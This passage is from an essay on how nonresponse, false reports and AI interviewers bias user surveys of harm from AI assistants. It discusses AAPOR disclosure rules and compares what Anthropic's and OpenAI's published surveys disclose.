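| 2% false reports, 20% of harm hidden | 3.2% | 3.2% to 4.3% | 2.8% and 6.7% |

All of these errors matter when a survey estimates a level, and a match with an outside figure doesn't rule them out. Faisal reports that just under 70% of participants in Anthropic's wellbeing study said life was going well or very well, close to the figure for the general public. Claude users may be doing about as well as everyone else, or they may be doing worse if the unhappiest users ignored the survey.

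Errors that stay constant over time partly cancel in a trend. A survey that prompts by session gets both levels wrong but correctly shows that harm doubled. With false reports, the same doubling raises the published figure by little more than a third.

Errors also have to stay the same between surveys to cancel, which is a strong assumption. Suppose harmed people are twice as likely to answer in spring, but a more neutral banner makes everyone equally likely to answer in autumn. If the harm rate doubles from 1.5% to 3.0% in the meantime, the survey estimate is 3.0% both times. News of a lawsuit could instead encourage more harmed people to answer, raising the estimate when harm has not increased.

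Changing the AI interviewer is just as risky. If a new model's questions are slightly more leading and raise the false positive rate from 2% to 3%, the published figure rises from 3.2% to 4.2%. A doubling of harm would produce almost the same rise. Anthropic runs its Economic Index Survey every month partly to measure how quickly people's views shift, so this error matters more there than in a one-off study. Whenever it changes the interviewer, it could assign the old and new versions to random halves of one month's sample.

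Sampling error is a much bigger problem when measuring a small change in the harm rate than when estimating the rate at one time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1.5% to 1.8%, the example company would need about 28,000 answers in each survey, even with no other errors. With the false reports and hidden harm from the table, it would need about 91,000. Collecting more answers can therefore be worthwhile for measuring a trend even when it would barely improve a single estimate.

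Comparisons between groups, and associations in general, depend most on who answers. The sixfold ratio changes little with prompting by session or with doubling harmed people's chance of answering in both groups. But the difference can disappear if harm affects participation differently in the two groups, as in the earlier example of annoyed light users and ashamed heavy users.

One comparison in Anthropic's 81,000 interviews has this weakness. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 18% of interviewees had no concerns about AI, compared with 8% in North America. Anthropic suggested several explanations, including less exposure to AI at work, and noted that Claude users are probably biased towards enthusiastic early adopters. Selection could produce the whole gap if having no concerns raised a person's chance of being interviewed 2.5 times as much in Sub-Saharan Africa as in North America. That difference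 is large, so selection more likely explains part of the gap than all of it.

### Showing that a harm exists

A biased sample can be enough to show that a harm exists. One of Anthropic's interviewees, from South Korea, described turning to Claude while a friendship was under strain and regretted not talking to the friend: "That's how I lost that friend." If the account is accurate, it shows that talking to an assistant can contribute to the loss of a friendship, whatever the response rate. Claude may not have been the main cause, since the friendship was already strained, but a company could still use the account to write a better survey question.

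False reports are the main danger in concluding that a harm exists. If nobody had experienced the harm but 2% of respondents reported it anyway, 3,000 responses would include 60 reports. A count of reports therefore doesn't prove that the harm exists, but a few detailed accounts that fit the usage records might.

Showing that a harm is absent is much harder. If none of 3,000 respondents reported it, a survey with a perfect question and no selection bias could rule out rates above about 0.1%. That limit would not apply to people who had quit using the assistant if the survey never reached them.

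### What a reader needs to repeat the calculation

Given the right inputs, an outsider can correct the errors in a published figure, starting with the last one to occur. For the combined survey's 7.7%, correcting for false reports and hidden harm gives 7.3%. Harmed people were twice as likely to answer, so the next step is to halve the odds, which gives 3.8%. If the company publishes separate figures for light and heavy users, the outsider can take both steps within each group and then weight the groups to their true shares of 90% and 10%, which gives 1.5%. The order matters because reversing the first two steps would give 2.6% instead of 3.8%.

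For a reader to attempt this, the company has to publish:

- the frame
- exclusions, both before the invitation and during cleaning
- the trigger rule, including the chance that the prompt appeared in any one session and how long the survey stayed open
- the number of people invited, preferably split by amount of use
- the number of people left at each stage, from those who were shown the prompt to those whose answers it kept
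- the exact wording of the invitation, the harm question and anything that came before it
- the weights, or a statement that it used none
- the usage records it linked to the answers, and how many respondents it lost by linking them
- any follow-up of people who did not answer, with its own response rate

The reader would still have to guess how much being harmed changes a person's chance of answering, unless the company ran a follow-up. The reader would also have to guess the false positive rate unless it was measured.

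### AAPOR's disclosure rules

Most of this list appears in *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which AAPOR's members amended in June. The Code lists 12 items that researchers should publish with their results, including the frame, eligibility rules, exact wording, dates, payments, weighting and any data they excluded. Researchers who did not weight the answers have to say so, and readers shouldn't have to search several documents to find the information.

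The counts needed to calculate a response rate are not among the 12 items. Researchers only have to provide them on request, within 30 days. Most readers of a harm figure will never ask, so an AI company should publish the counts immediately, since it already has them in its logs. The Code's lists also have no item specifically about linking answers to usage records, which few pollsters can do.

The AAPOR Code's rule on precision fits these surveys poorly. Researchers who use a probability sample should report a margin of error, while those who use volunteers may do so only if they describe and justify the statistical model behind it. The rule depends on how researchers selected people, regardless of how many replied. A company that invites accounts at random and hears from 3% of them can publish an estimate of "3.0%, plus or minus 0.6 points" even if the true rate is 1.5%. Elsewhere, AAPOR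 tells researchers not to claim more confidence than their data and methods warrant. An AI company could follow that principle by reporting a range for nonresponse error next to the sampling margin.

Surveys conducted by AI interviewers need further disclosures. The AAPOR task force report *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) argues that readers know roughly what to expect from trained call-centre staff but learn very little from being told that an AI system conducted the interviews. It requires researchers to disclose what the AI did, whether and how people checked its work, and how many humans responded. It also encourages them to publish the model's version, its prompts and whether it retained information from earlier interactions.

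Memory could greatly affect the results of a survey run inside an assistant. An interviewer that can recall a user's earlier chats about loneliness may ask that user more about loneliness than it asks others, and so find more of it. The Code covers instructions to chatbots as well as to human interviewers, so the published methods should include a request not to share health details, like the one in the transcript from Anthropic's interviewer.

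The task force doesn't prescribe how people should check the AI's work, but one of its example statements describes researchers fully reviewing a random 10% of interviews. This would be inefficient for a rare harm. With 3,000 interviews, reviewers would read 300, and if the model wrongly labelled 1% of those as harm, they would find about three mistakes. That result is consistent with an error rate anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%, so false labels could be trivial or the largest error in the budget. If the model labels 95 interviews as harm, reading all 95 takes less work and can catch every false label. Reviewers would also need to read a random sample of the rest to find harms that the model missed.

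### What the companies have published

The table applies the list to four company surveys. A blank cell means the main published accounts omit the item. The longer appendices Anthropic has published for its three studies may fill some of the blanks. The wellbeing column is based on Anthropic's announcements and press reports.

| | OpenAI's pop-up | 81,000 interviews | Economic Index Survey | Wellbeing study |
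|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | Voice users who visit the website | Free, Pro and Max accounts at least two weeks old | Personal accounts at least two weeks old | A small subset of Claude users |
| Exclusions | Under-18s | People who skipped the concerns question | People with fewer than five sessions | |
| Trigger rule | Pop-up, with a daily rule for adding heavy users | Pop-up for one week, plus an open link | Monthly random draw, then a banner or email | |
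| Number invited | | | | |
| Answers at each stage | 4,076 in total | 80,508 after cleaning | About 9,700 after linking and exclusions | 2,192, then 624 |
| Wording | Yes | Main questions | Some questions | |
| Weighting | Reported two groups separately | | | |
| Links to records | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
| Follow-up of nonrespondents | | | | |

The Economic Index Survey has the most useful sampling design of the four for estimating a level, but it doesn't report how many people were invited, so readers can't calculate its response rate. The companies' accounts give the most detail about who could have been invited and the least about who declined.

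Anthropic discloses much more about its survey of the American public. For the Public Record, it lists the population, dates, quotas and weighting variables, and explains that people who skipped a question or answered "don't know" stay in the denominator. It also gives the unweighted size of one subgroup, the 2,717 people who use AI daily both at work and at home, though AAPOR requires subgroup sizes only on request. The Public Record reports a margin of error even though its sample consists of volunteers from an online panel and its methods appendix describes no model to justify that margin. Still, it shows that the company can fit most of the necessary information into about a page.

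A company may have good reasons to withhold some numbers. If it invites every user, competitors can closely estimate how many active users it has from the number of invitations. It could publish response rates for light and heavy users instead of counts. Inviting a random sample avoids the problem, since competitors can't infer the total from "we invited 100,000 accounts". AAPOR allows researchers to withhold the counts if they explain why and list the omission as a limitation of the study.

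Privacy is a better reason for withholding interviews. Someone who described losing a particular friend might be recognisable even after the company removed names, and AAPOR's Code tells researchers to consider how readily available AI tools could identify participants. The company can keep the transcripts private and still publish the interviewer's prompt, the definition of each harm and the number of interviews that people checked.
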